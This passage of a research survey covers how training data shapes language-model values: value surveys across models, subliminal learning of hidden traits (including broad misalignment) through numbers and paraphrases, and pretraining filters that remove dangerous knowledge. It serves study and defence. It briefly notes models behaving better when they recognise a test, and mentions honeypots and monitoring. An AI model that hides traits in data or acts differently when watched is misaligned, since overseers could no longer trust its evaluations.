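With enough models, a statistical analysis might separate some of these causes. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) surveyed 106 models, 83 open and 23 closed, using 242 questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey. They asked each question in 625 situations that varied in economic pressure and social rank, among other things. They then converted the answers into scores for ten values from psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, including achievement, benevolence, tradition and *stimulation* (excitement and novelty).

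For each value, they used the model's score without any added situation in a regression:

score = β₀ + β₁ · log(number of weights) + β₂ · stage + β₃ · family + error

In Zhang and colleagues' equation, stage is 0 for a base model and 1 for an assistant, and family records whether the model is, for example, a Llama or a Qwen. The coefficient β₁ describes how a score changes with size among models of the same stage and family. β₂ compares assistants with base models of the same size and family, and β₃ compares families at the same size and stage. Zhang and colleagues don't report the fitted coefficients, so the study gives no figure for how much a model's values vary with its size, training stage or family.

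Their results for individual models suggest that family isn't always the best guide to values:

| Model | Three strongest values |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion weights | Achievement, benevolence, hedonism |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | Achievement, benevolence, hedonism |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Self-direction, achievement, stimulation |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | Self-direction, universalism, hedonism |

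The two smallest models have the same profile despite coming from different families, while the three Qwen models differ from one another. Yet Christian and colleagues built reward models from the assistant versions of those two small models and found a lasting difference in how the reward models ranked agency and communion. Whether two models have similar values evidently depends on how researchers measure them.

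The survey measure also has problems. Zhang and colleagues used five language models to label the values each question reflects. All five assigned a question about the importance of friends to stimulation and conformity, although benevolence, which concerns the welfare of people close to us, seems a more natural choice. A model that rates friends as very important therefore scores higher on stimulation, which concerns excitement and novelty. This makes the names of the values less reliable, but it doesn't necessarily bias comparisons with people, because human answers are scored in the same way.

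The regression also assumes that turning a base model into an assistant changes a value by the same amount in every family. Other results in the study cast doubt on this. Zhang and colleagues placed each model on a two-dimensional map of values and measured its distance from the human average:

| Model | Base model | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 1.7 | 7.7 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 6.4 | 0.9 |
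| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 2.4 | 10.6 |

Post-training moved the larger Qwen3 model much closer to the human average and the other two much further from it. Reducing ten values to two dimensions distorts distances, so the exact distances are unreliable. But if post-training has opposite effects in different models, a single coefficient for post-training would average those effects and could be close to zero even when every model changed a lot.

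Zhang and colleagues also classify values by what it takes to change them. In the two models they tested, changing the prompt was enough for most values. Prompts, written reasoning and fine-tuning did not move the value "tradition" far enough in the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model, so they label it "pre-train locked". Because they reached this label by elimination, it shows only that the methods they tried were too weak, not that different pretraining would have changed the value.

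### What a model family combines

The effect of model family would be hard to interpret even with published coefficients. Models in one family usually share much of their training data, a tokenizer, an architecture and a post-training recipe, and the coefficient for family combines the effects of all of these. Adding more Llama and Qwen models would make the estimate more precise but would not separate these effects.

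The invented laboratory from earlier, which trained both networks on both corpora, shows why. Network X made bad choices 60% of the time with corpus A and 20% with corpus B, while network Y made them 40% of the time with corpus A and 16% with corpus B. Suppose only two of these models existed, one from a company that used network X with corpus A and the other from a rival that used network Y with corpus B. An outside researcher would see rates of 60% and 16%, a 44-point difference between families.

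With all four results, we can split the 44-point difference into corpus and network effects in two ways. Changing the corpus first lowers the rate by 40 points, and then changing the network lowers it by another 4. Changing the network first lowers it by 20 points, and then changing the corpus lowers it by another 24. The outside researcher can't calculate either split, because both require results from models that nobody trained.

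The causes of similarities between families are just as unclear. The closed models in the survey were on average almost twice as far from the human average as people typically are from one another, and most had stimulation among their three strongest values. Zhang and colleagues suggest that both pretraining text and post-training rewards push models towards socially approved answers. But the companies that make these models use similar networks, overlapping web text and similar post-training methods, any of which could explain the resemblance.

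Some existing models avoid this problem. Michaelov and colleagues' 18 models have different architectures but the same training text, while talkie and its twin share an architecture and were trained on text from different periods. Researchers could compare the models within each set by giving them the same tests of disposition. The 18 models are probably too small to answer questions about a dilemma, but researchers could compare the probabilities they give to a good and a bad ending of a very simple story. The talkie pair is large enough for more demanding tests, provided the wording doesn't favour either period.

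## Traits passed on through numbers and paraphrases

Subliminal learning differs from the experiments on content so far in that a reader can't see how the training text relates to the trait. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), who first reported it in *Subliminal Learning*, used two copies of the same model. They told one copy, the teacher, in a system prompt that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any output that referred to the trait, then fine-tuned the other copy, the student, on the remaining numbers without the system prompt. The student chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the baseline, as Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) recount in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*.

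Code and written solutions to mathematics problems also transmitted traits. Numbers from a teacher fine-tuned to be broadly misaligned did too, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations. But they found no transfer between models that started from different random weights.

### Why a shared starting point helps

Suppose that teacher and student start with identical weights, and that learning a trait moves the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. Let J be the matrix that records how each weight affects the outputs that the student will copy, such as the probabilities of numbers. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. A training step of size η that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by

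δ = η JᵀJΔ

and the overlap between this change and the teacher's is

δ · Δ = η |JΔ|² ≥ 0

The student's first step therefore can't lead away from the teacher's change, whatever the outputs are about. If Δ was a training step towards a preference for owls, the student also moves towards that preference, or at least not away from it. A network with different weights has a different J, so copying the same numbers may require an unrelated change.

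*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that this guarantee covers only the first step, close to the shared starting point. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested training over many steps. Their small network had ten outputs for recognising handwritten digits and three spare outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits using the first ten. The student started with the same initial weights and learned only to match the teacher's three spare outputs on images of random noise. It then recognised 55% of real digits on average, compared with 10% for guessing.

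The student's steps were only slightly aligned with the direction that improves digit recognition, with an average cosine of 0.0075 (1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation). When the researchers removed the part of each step that lay in that direction, accuracy fell to 10%, although the student matched the spare outputs just as well. The student's skill had therefore come from many small movements in that direction adding up. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) uses similar algebra to explain why transfer improves with more spare outputs.

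A teacher with a system prompt has the same weights as the student, so the argument doesn't apply to it directly. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found that the prompt shifts the teacher's internal activity in roughly one direction, much like the persona vectors described earlier. Fine-tuning on the numbers gives the student a similar shift. When the researchers removed the shift from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, almost none of the trait transferred.

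This also helps explain why some traits don't transfer. In one model, adding the directions for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs to its activity did not make it prefer those animals, and students didn't acquire those preferences either.

### Transfer between different models

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested how much teacher and student need to have in common. They used Pythia models with 160 million weights, which researchers had pretrained several times with different initial weights or with the data in a different order. Some released models that were supposed to have different initial weights had been reset to the same ones after the first step, so Tang and colleagues had to retrain models to make the comparison.

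Teacher models were fine-tuned to prefer an animal, and student models were then trained on numbers the teachers generated. Control students were trained on numbers from an unmodified model. The table shows how many students gave the animal a higher probability than every control student did, and the typical gain among those students.

| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median gain among them |
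|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initial weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Chance would rarely put more than 5% of students above every control, so some transfer occurred in all four cases. Transfer therefore does not require a shared starting point, contrary to what the first report suggested, but it is far stronger within a single model. Some preferences even passed between Pythia and OLMo models, which have different architectures. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long fine-tuning that also damaged the student's general language ability.

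In OLMo models with a billion weights, the median gain was 9.6 points within the same finished model and 2 to 4 points between different ones. Sharing initial weights gave no advantage over sharing a corpus.

The researchers also trained students on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. The preference then passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. This is less surprising, because those probabilities cover animal names even when the text contains none. In a related test, leaving the animal names out of the comparison greatly reduced transfer.

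### How transfer develops during pretraining

Tang and colleagues repeated the number experiment at checkpoints from Pythia's pretraining. Teachers made from early checkpoints learned the preference almost perfectly, but the numbers they generated had little effect on students from the same checkpoint. Transfer rose sharply only later in pretraining, at a point that varied between models.

They then paired teachers and students from different checkpoints of the same run. The ability to transmit a preference and the ability to acquire one developed separately. For instance, numbers from a teacher made at step 85,000 affected students from later checkpoints more than a student from step 85,000. Initial weights alone can't explain this pattern, since all the checkpoints in a run share them. Pretraining has to build both the teacher's ability to transmit a preference and the student's ability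 to acquire it.

### What the numbers carry

A teacher's preference could affect the order of its numbers, how they relate to the prompt, or how often it writes each one. To separate these effects, Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in a teacher's answers. They then took number lists from an unmodified model and replaced every number with a random draw from those frequencies. The new lists had no meaningful order or connection to the prompt.

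Across four animals and three Pythia models, the resampled lists kept between 40% and 92% of the original effect. With the original Pythia model and dogs, for example, students gave "dog" a probability of 73% after the teacher's own numbers, 46% after the resampled ones and 1% after the control numbers. The resampled numbers kept (46 − 1) / (73 − 1), or about 62%, of the effect. This comparison somewhat favours the resampled lists, because they held about ten numbers each and the teacher's own lists often held only one. With a single resampled number per list, 29% of the effect remained.

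In these models, a large part of the signal is how often each number appears. Transfer also depends on which numbers are frequent. When the researchers kept the same set of frequencies but reassigned them among numbers of equal length, transfer fell close to the control level in five of six comparisons.

The feature of the data that carries the trait also differs between models. In OLMo models, resampled numbers kept only 5% to 36% of the effect. In larger, post-trained models, earlier researchers found that shuffling a teacher's numbers across its answers removed most of the transfer, which suggests that order or context mattered more in those models.

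A model can sometimes detect traits in such numbers that people can't see. On average, no system prompt makes a teacher's numbers more predictable than the one that produced them. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) therefore uses the original model to search for a prompt that makes the numbers as predictable as possible. The recovered prompts named the teacher's animal in 18 of 20 attempts. The method also worked on some datasets from which students had acquired no preference, so a trait can fail to transfer even when its signal is in the data.

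### Paraphrases with a fixed meaning

Numbers are an unusual kind of training data, so Gisler and colleagues tested ordinary sentences. They gave GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, a system prompt expressing love for an animal and asked it to paraphrase 1,000 sentences on subjects such as software and microscopes. Another model scored how faithful each paraphrase was, and the researchers kept only those that scored above 0.95 out of 1 and contained no words associated with the animal. They fine-tuned students on 10,000 of these and compared them with students trained on paraphrases from a teacher without the system prompt.

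| Animal | Increase in preference |
|---|---|
| Dolphin | 19.1 points |
| Eagle | 11.1 points |
| Owl | 3.6 points (could be chance) |
| Elephant | 2.6 points |
| Wolf | 2.1 points |

Two of the five preferences therefore transferred strongly. The researchers next had the dolphin-loving teacher paraphrase sentences that insulted dolphins, and did the same with eagles. Preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points and preference for eagles by 12.8.

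Content had little effect in this setting to begin with, so the result doesn't show that wording generally outweighs content. Training on insulting sentences paraphrased by a teacher without a preference did not make the student favour either animal less. The student was learning to paraphrase statements, which doesn't require agreeing with them. Documents that describe how an AI assistant behaves might counteract a hidden signal much more strongly.

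The filtering was strict, but no human checked the paraphrases systematically. A second model rejected about 2% of the paraphrases on neutral subjects, and a few paraphrases of the insults were milder than the originals. Such cases seem too rare to explain the whole effect, although both models could have missed subtler differences in meaning.

### Related traits move together

Most studies test a student only for the teacher's own trait. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured how training on one teacher's output changed a whole set of possible answers. For a teacher with trait z and a possible answer z′, they averaged the following over ten questions:

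gain(z, z′) = log [P_after(z′) / P_before(z′)]

The experiments covered 30 traits in each of several categories, including colours, animals and cities. Across all five models and every kind of carrier tested, gains were concentrated among traits related to the teacher's. For example, a teacher told to love emerald could raise the probability of "green" more than that of "emerald". In 75% of 900 cases, another trait gained more than the teacher's own.

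When the teacher loved vermilion, the student's gains for red, crimson, scarlet and vermilion were about equal after 50 steps. By the end of training, the probability of "red" was typically about 50,000 times as high as in a control student, while that of "vermilion" was only about 17% higher. A developer who tested this student only for a love of vermilion would have missed nearly all of the change.

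The student had presumably learned from its earlier training on text that vermilion is a kind of red. Training on the numbers pushed it towards a group of related ideas that the content of that text had already linked together. Zhao and Zhong studied only students that started from the same model as their teacher, so the pattern may not hold for transfer between different models.

### A fragile effect

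Subliminal learning is easy to disrupt. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) reports that demonstrations usually need tens of thousands of generated examples. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports transfer in eight new tasks, but in text summarisation, a preference for whales transferred almost perfectly while a preference for giraffes did not transfer at all.

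*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) examined how the fine-tuning method affects transfer. Most experiments use LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones, called an adapter. Transfer was strongest with adapters of intermediate size, and the best size depended on the animal. Transfer disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights.

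The context mattered just as much. One Qwen model was fine-tuned on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using a system prompt that said it was ChatGPT. When tested with the same system prompt, the model named wolves up to 98% of the time, compared with 9% before training. With a system prompt that said it was Qwen, the rate was about 1%, so the training had hardly produced a general preference for wolves.

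Nief and colleagues conclude that the effect is an artefact of LoRA. That now looks too strong, because Tang and colleagues observed transfer in Pythia while training all the weights, though with plain gradient descent and not with AdamW, a more common optimiser. Their result also contradicts the claim by Blank and colleagues that subliminal learning requires an optimiser that adapts its step size for each weight.

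### Between content and structure

The signal lies in how a particular trained network connects certain numbers with certain animals, so these results don't fit neatly into the division between content and formal structure. The trait isn't in the content of the numbers, because they don't refer to owls. It isn't in their formal structure either, because that would survive a change of symbols, and reassigning the frequencies to other numbers nearly eliminated transfer in Pythia. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) supports this view with an experiment in which adding random noise to the weights of both teacher and student made transfer 1.9 times as strong in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as strong in a Llama model.

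Subliminal learning is mostly an interaction between corpus and network, in the sense used for the invented laboratory with two of each. The same list of numbers can change one model's favourite animal and barely affect another's.

The teacher got its preference for owls from a system prompt or from training examples that plainly expressed it, and the student already had a concept of owls, so the numbers did not create the disposition from nothing. Content still matters, but it can enter earlier, in a different model, and leave no visible trace in the student's training data.

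Unlike a teacher model, a program that generates brackets or cellular automata has no preferences to pass on. In a preliminary study, Long and Paulo (2026, *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*) confirmed that training on uniformly random numbers left a small Llama model's preference for elephants roughly unchanged, at just under 20%. When they used the model itself to select which of those numbers to train it on, the rate rose to 80%. The numbers that worked differed between models, even between models trained by the same recipe with different random seeds. Meaningless data can therefore instil a preference without a teacher if someone uses the target model to select it.

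Reading a dataset can't fully show how it will affect a model. An inspector could correctly judge every paraphrase in it to be faithful and harmless, and training on it could still change the model's preferences. The risk is greatest when a closely related model generated the text. Training a model from random weights on web pages by millions of authors is very different, and Pythia's early checkpoints acquired little even from their own teachers.

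Subliminal learning is therefore unlikely to explain why Tice and colleagues' documents worked, because the models trained on them were pretrained separately from the models that wrote them. It is harder to rule out in Anthropic's experiments, where Claude rewrote some of the conversations used to train Claude models. Part of the benefit could have come from the traits of the Claude model that did the rewriting instead of the principles in the text.

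## Filtering, rewriting and replacing training data as alignment strategies

A filter selects text by its visible content, so it can't catch a trait that a model picks up from lists of numbers. Filtering can work better for facts, because a model usually learns a fact from text that states it. Researchers have therefore tested filtering most thoroughly as a way to keep models from learning dangerous facts. Some also hope to shape models' values by filtering, labelling, rewriting or replacing text.

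### Removing dangerous knowledge

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering the data. To avoid working with dangerous material, they tested the models on questions experts had designed as a harmless stand-in.

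A language model compiled a list of terms from about 24,000 documents on the unwanted subjects. A program then searched the training data for documents with two or more of these terms, and a small classifier decided which of those to remove. About 92% of pretraining documents never reached the classifier, so it used less than 1% as much computation as training the model. A stricter version removed every document that the search found.

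The filtered models scored at chance level when the researchers measured the probability of each answer separately, and the tests detected no loss of general ability. Filtering had a weaker effect when the models could see all the answers together, perhaps because such questions contain clues. In the original version of the test, always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46%.

This ignorance was hard to undo. The researchers fine-tuned the models on roughly 300 million tokens of text on the unwanted subjects, and the filtered models resisted learning them for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with the best post-training safeguards. One of those safeguards, *circuit breaking*, scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid it but didn't give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

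Filtering gave no protection when the prompt supplied the missing facts. On 1,000 questions easily answered from the abstract of a biology paper, the filtered models did well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking largely prevented this, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination held up when fine-tuning was combined with supplied abstracts. A model that can search the web may therefore recover much of what a filter removed, though O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could also run such a search without the model.

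The researchers also tried teaching models false biology by having a language model rewrite the dangerous documents with errors, then mixing the results into midtraining. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone. Fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores, possibly because the documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit clues in the questions.

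Anthropic's filter had a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on a four-option test fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing gives 25%, the filter removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 33%

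Scores on the other tests showed no significant drop. But the researchers had trouble predicting which filter would work. A version of Claude with written instructions was their most accurate classifier on synthetic documents, but when they added it to the filter as a second stage, the trained model's score on the weapons test rose slightly instead of falling. They suspect real web pages differ too much from the synthetic documents. A developer may therefore have to pretrain a model on the filtered text to find out whether a filter works.

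### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Removing whole documents also discards harmless text. An article about growing vegetables in water might mention salmonella in only one sentence. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead. They tried to remove medical knowledge, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while preserving related subjects such as biology.

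The researchers labelled the tokens using features inside an existing language model that respond to medical text. They then trained a much smaller classifier on a sample of these labels. The classifier reads the text on both sides of a token, because a word like "virus" can belong to medicine or to computer security. In one version of the filtering, the new language model could read the medical tokens but was not trained to predict them. In another, a blank marker replaced those tokens.

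Rathi and Radford compared each filtered model with unfiltered models that predicted medical text equally badly:

slowdown = computation used by the filtered model / computation an unfiltered model needs for the same medical loss

For the study's largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, the slowdown was more than 7,000-fold with blank markers and about 30-fold with document filtering. The study's models spanned only about a hundredfold range of computation, so the first figure seems to depend on extending the trend beyond the smallest unfiltered model. But the slowdown clearly grew with model size, and filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams. One filtered model stated that bone cysts are a type of bacteria. Token filtering slightly reduced biology scores and had no effect on more distant subjects.

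A possible objection to filtering is that a model has to understand a danger to refuse to help with it. Rathi and Radford tested this by training models to refuse health questions but answer other questions. The model with blank markers refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and still answered ordinary questions. The model with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

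The researchers suggest that a model can refuse correctly just by detecting unfamiliar tokens in a question. This wouldn't help it tell one forbidden subject from another. Filtered models were worse than unfiltered ones at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, so a developer couldn't easily set different rules for the two.

Another weakness is that even a small increase in the rate of labelling errors made the filter much less effective. A developer can compensate by removing more borderline tokens, but this somewhat reduces general performance.

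### Hacking skill in Kimi K3.1 Pro

A skill is harder to filter out than a set of facts. In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro after deliberately reducing the model's hacking ability. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company had traced this ability to security-related material in midtraining and security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept general programming tasks.

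Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the results of the company's test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |

Without the removal, the new training raised the score by 57.2 points. The removal reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. Much of the remaining gain probably came from general programming ability, since finding and repairing a flaw in a program both require understanding how the program works.

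Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a post-trained version of Kimi K3, so this wasn't a test of pretraining filters. The model probably kept whatever K3 had learned about security in pretraining, and an earlier filter might have had a larger effect. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists two relevant unknowns: whether filters can limit harmful skills that overlap with useful ones, as attacking computers overlaps with defending them, and whether unsafe skills can emerge from data that has passed a filter. Moonshot's result suggests that the overlap is a serious problem, but it can't show how much hacking skill a model would develop from harmless code alone.

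### Why a disposition is harder to remove

Suppose a dangerous procedure has eight steps, with ten plausible options at each. A model that has no information about the right options has a one in 100 million chance of guessing them all. Deciding whether to deceive someone involves only two options, and any model trained on ordinary fiction will have learned both. Removing every document about deceptive AI systems would still leave such a model able to deceive.

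If a developer removes all text about a virus from the training data, the model gives useless answers about it, which is what the developer wants. But a model trained without any text about AI systems still has to behave somehow when it plays one, and will base its behaviour on other text. A developer who wants to change a disposition therefore has to consider what the model will learn from the text that remains.

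O'Brien and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from conflicting results. Their filter gave lasting protection against biological knowledge, but other researchers found that filtering out toxic or generally harmful text sometimes made assistants easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise knowledge comes from a small set of documents, whereas tendencies such as toxicity or compliance with harmful requests don't depend on it. This hypothesis needs some qualification, because Tice and colleagues' filter for text about AI did reduce bad choices, though much less than adding good examples did.

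Some filtering proposals could affect both what a model knows and how it is inclined to behave. Chen and colleagues suggest filtering out papers that describe how AI systems could cheat or sabotage their developers' work, which might make a model less capable of such behaviour and less inclined towards it. Rathi and Radford suggest removing information about honeypots and about how developers monitor a model's reasoning. Given the evidence on knowledge, this filtering is more likely to reduce a model's capabilities than to change its inclinations. A model that had never read about honeypots would probably be worse at recognising one, though it might work out the idea or find it through a web search. Its reasons for behaving well or badly could stay the same.

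### Labels and rewriting

Instead of discarding bad text, a developer can label it. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), by Korbak and colleagues, is an early example. An automatic scorer gives each sentence or line x a score R(x), for instance for how free it is of toxic language. The label depends on a threshold t:

label(x) = good if R(x) ≥ t, and bad otherwise

Each training segment starts with a marker for its label, so the model learns two distributions, P(x | good) and P(x | bad). To get acceptable text, the developer starts the output with the "good" marker. The method assumes that a model can learn useful language from bad text without writing like that text by default. In the persona account, the marker indicates which kind of writer to simulate.

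Models trained with the labels lost some general ability, perhaps because unlabelled text had become unfamiliar to them. Korbak and colleagues think that including some unlabelled sentences in training reduces this problem. They also tried introducing labels late, by fine-tuning an existing model on 1.6 billion tokens. The model's alignment and general ability both dropped noticeably for the first 100 million tokens.

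Labelling doesn't suit dangerous knowledge. As Chen and colleagues point out, the model still learns the harmful material, and a jailbreak may bring it out. Anyone who has the weights can also start the output with the "bad" marker to elicit it.

*Safety Pretraining* (2025), which produced the SafeLM models, combines several changes to the training data, including filtering, labelling and rewriting. It used language models to rate text on five levels of risk, then used 600,000 rated samples to adjust the filter. To rate the full corpus, it scored each document with two methods and kept the higher risk score, which catches more harmful text but also flags more harmless text.

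When O'Brien and colleagues later tested some of these models, variants of a filtered model did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. Prompts containing several examples of harmful answers could still manipulate the filtered variants. By contrast, O'Brien and colleagues' own filter had a lasting effect on models' biological knowledge.

Rewriting relies on the assumption that a model can learn a document's facts without its attitude. Evidence that rewriting works on its own is limited. Sam and colleagues combined rewritten harmful text with examples of refusals, so their results don't show how much the rewriting contributed. Tice and colleagues' rewritten novels were much less effective than their main set of good examples. The most promising related result comes from *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, which added comments from the assistant and left the original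 text unchanged. Rewriting may work best when it shows the model how its own character would respond to a text, rather than just a more pleasant version of the text.

### Keeping some bad text

Li and colleagues suggest in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) that developers may benefit from leaving some toxic text in the corpus. They pretrained models on different amounts of it, then applied several methods for making the models less toxic. More toxic data made the models produce more toxic text at first, but also made that toxicity easier to reduce later.

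The proposed explanation is that training on more toxic text can help a network separate toxicity from other concepts. A network often represents a concept as a direction in its internal activity, as with the persona vectors described earlier. If it has seen little toxic text, the direction for toxicity may overlap with those for other concepts, such as anger or medical descriptions of the body. Li and colleagues found that models trained on more toxic data represented toxicity more distinctly from other concepts and were better at recognising toxic text.

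A small calculation shows why the separation helps. Suppose that a developer reduces toxicity by removing all activity along the direction v. Another concept has direction u, and both directions have length one. If their cosine is c, the operation changes u to

u − c·v

which has a squared length of 1 − c². With a cosine of 0.6, the other concept loses 36% of its squared strength, but with a cosine of 0.1 it loses only 1%. The developer can then suppress toxicity strongly without doing much damage to anything else.

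This is consistent with the refusal results for filtered medical text. A model can recognise a medical question from words it has hardly ever seen, but toxic text consists mostly of ordinary words. Rathi and Radford argue that a model needs examples of those words in toxic use to learn to tell toxic uses from harmless ones.

The benefit has limits, since too much toxic data can make a model harder to correct. Li and colleagues did not determine the best amount, and they studied only toxicity, though they suggest testing other traits. Tice and colleagues got mixed results with examples of bad AI behaviour, depending on when the models saw them. Keeping bad text also works only if the later correction succeeds and lasts, which is a particular problem if other people can fine-tune the model.

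### Learning computation first and meaning later

Lee and colleagues have the more radical goal of pretraining entirely on clean synthetic data, such as the output of cellular automata, and then teaching the model meaning from a small, curated collection of human text. This assumes that a model can get most of its competence from formal structure and can learn content later from much less data.

Their experiments, which they describe as an early prototype, are far from this goal. In the web-text experiment, automaton data made up less than 2% of the training tokens. The proposal would reverse these proportions. But even a small share of automata slightly worsened prediction in Stern and colleagues' compute-matched tests. A network trained on no text, like Cowsik and colleagues', also lacks the facts and conventions an assistant needs, so the small corpus would have to supply them.

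If such a model worked, its developers could inspect its sources much more thoroughly. Suppose the human text came to a billion tokens, or roughly 750 million words. At 250 words a minute and 2,000 hours a year, one person would need 25 years to read it all, and a team of 50 would need six months. At the same rate, one person would need nearly 150,000 years to read the 5.9 trillion tokens of Olmo 3's pretraining data.

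But inspecting a small corpus would not guarantee a cleaner behavioural prior, because each document would matter more. For example, if a small corpus had 1,000 documents about AI systems, 50 of which showed bad behaviour, mistakenly adding another 100 bad ones would raise the share of bad behaviour from 5% to about 14%. In a web corpus with a million such documents and the same starting share, adding another 100 would raise it by about 0.01 percentage points. Tice and colleagues' results show that a model's behaviour doesn't follow these frequencies exactly, but curators' mistakes and preferences would still be less likely to average out in a small corpus.

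Gaps in a small training corpus could be as serious as mistakes in it. A model probably learns norms such as honesty largely from ordinary writing about people, and a small corpus would contain fewer examples of how those norms apply in unusual situations. The model might also need to search the web for facts missing from its training. It would then have uncurated text in its prompt, despite having been trained on fewer examples of how people disagree, exaggerate or lie.

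If the curators used a language model to write the corpus, that model's habits and values could also shape much of the new model's prior. If the two models were closely related, some of this influence might be impossible to detect by reading the documents.

No one has trained and tested a model of this kind. A useful first experiment would be to train several copies of the same synthetically trained network on different random halves of a curated collection, then post-train them identically. If the resulting assistants made very different choices in the same dilemmas, their values would depend too much on which documents happened to be included. Researchers could then enlarge the collection until the differences became small.

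### Putting values into every document

In *From Model Training to Model Raising*, Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) propose making a model's knowledge, skills and values hard to separate. This is nearly the opposite of Lee and colleagues' aim of separating general computation from human meaning. Aydin and colleagues would rewrite the training corpus as the experience of a single narrator. Before the text of *Moby Dick*, for example, the narrator might say that it is reading the novel today. A biography of a scientist who falsified data might include the narrator's thoughts on how one lie led to others.

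The training data would also include scripted conversations in which the narrator is a student or a family member. The material would progress from simple to complex instead of appearing in random order. A model might first read definitions of honesty, then historical examples of corruption, and later difficult dilemmas in journalism or medicine. Aydin and colleagues expect the narrator to become the model's default character and undesirable characters to take hold less easily.

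The idea of rewriting training data around a narrator was proposed without experiments, but the first-person reflections in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* implement part of it with much less rewriting. Their success supports using a narrator, but also suggests that a developer may not need to rewrite everything. The simplest change, adding a sentence that says the narrator is reading a book, may not teach the model much. If similar sentences precede both honest and dishonest texts, the model can't learn from them which kind the narrator approves of.

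Aydin and colleagues propose having an existing language model rewrite the training corpus, hoping that its values would become more deeply rooted in the new model. Any mistakes in those values could also become more deeply rooted. They also acknowledge that a model trained this way might not adapt easily to very different roles, which some customers would see as a disadvantage.

### Costs and tests

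Running a filter takes fairly little computation, but the text it removes may be useful for training. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) argues that when a developer has plenty of computation and limited text, a language model may learn best with no filter at all. This argument is about general performance, so it doesn't rule out removing dangerous facts. It does mean that losing text to a broad filter could hurt performance more as developers run short of new text.

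Rewriting an entire corpus takes far more computation. A model uses roughly two operations per weight for each token it reads or writes, and about six for each token in training. If the rewriting model is as large as the new one and the text stays the same length, rewriting would take about two thirds as much computation as the pretraining itself. A larger rewriting model would take proportionally more. Adding short comments to selected documents would take much less.

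| Strategy | Main cost | What a test requires |
|---|---|---|
| Removing knowledge | Lost text | Exams, attempts to restore the knowledge |
| Labelling | Scoring the corpus, some lost ability | Output with and without the "good" marker |
| Keeping some toxic text | Worse behaviour before correction | Several models with different amounts |
| Synthetic data, then a small corpus | Probably lost knowledge | A new kind of model |
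| Rewriting everything | Computation for rewriting | Pretraining on the new corpus |

Missing knowledge is the easiest result to test. Researchers can give the model an exam, then measure how much fine-tuning it takes to restore the knowledge. Values need a much wider range of tests, because a model that behaves well in one situation may behave badly in another, and it may behave better when it recognises a test.

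### Open-weight and closed developers

Developers who publish their weights gain the most from removing knowledge, because they can't monitor how people use the model or recall it after release. Any protection has to be in the weights. Restoring the knowledge takes suitable data as well as computation. O'Brien and colleagues note that the documents and questions they used, which cover only a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, cost over $200,000 to create.

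A better disposition gives weaker protection against deliberate misuse, because users can fine-tune an open-weight model to follow different values, and the model will still have the facts and skills they need. Good values from pretraining could still help ordinary users if they survive harmless fine-tuning, as the effect of Tice and colleagues' good examples did.

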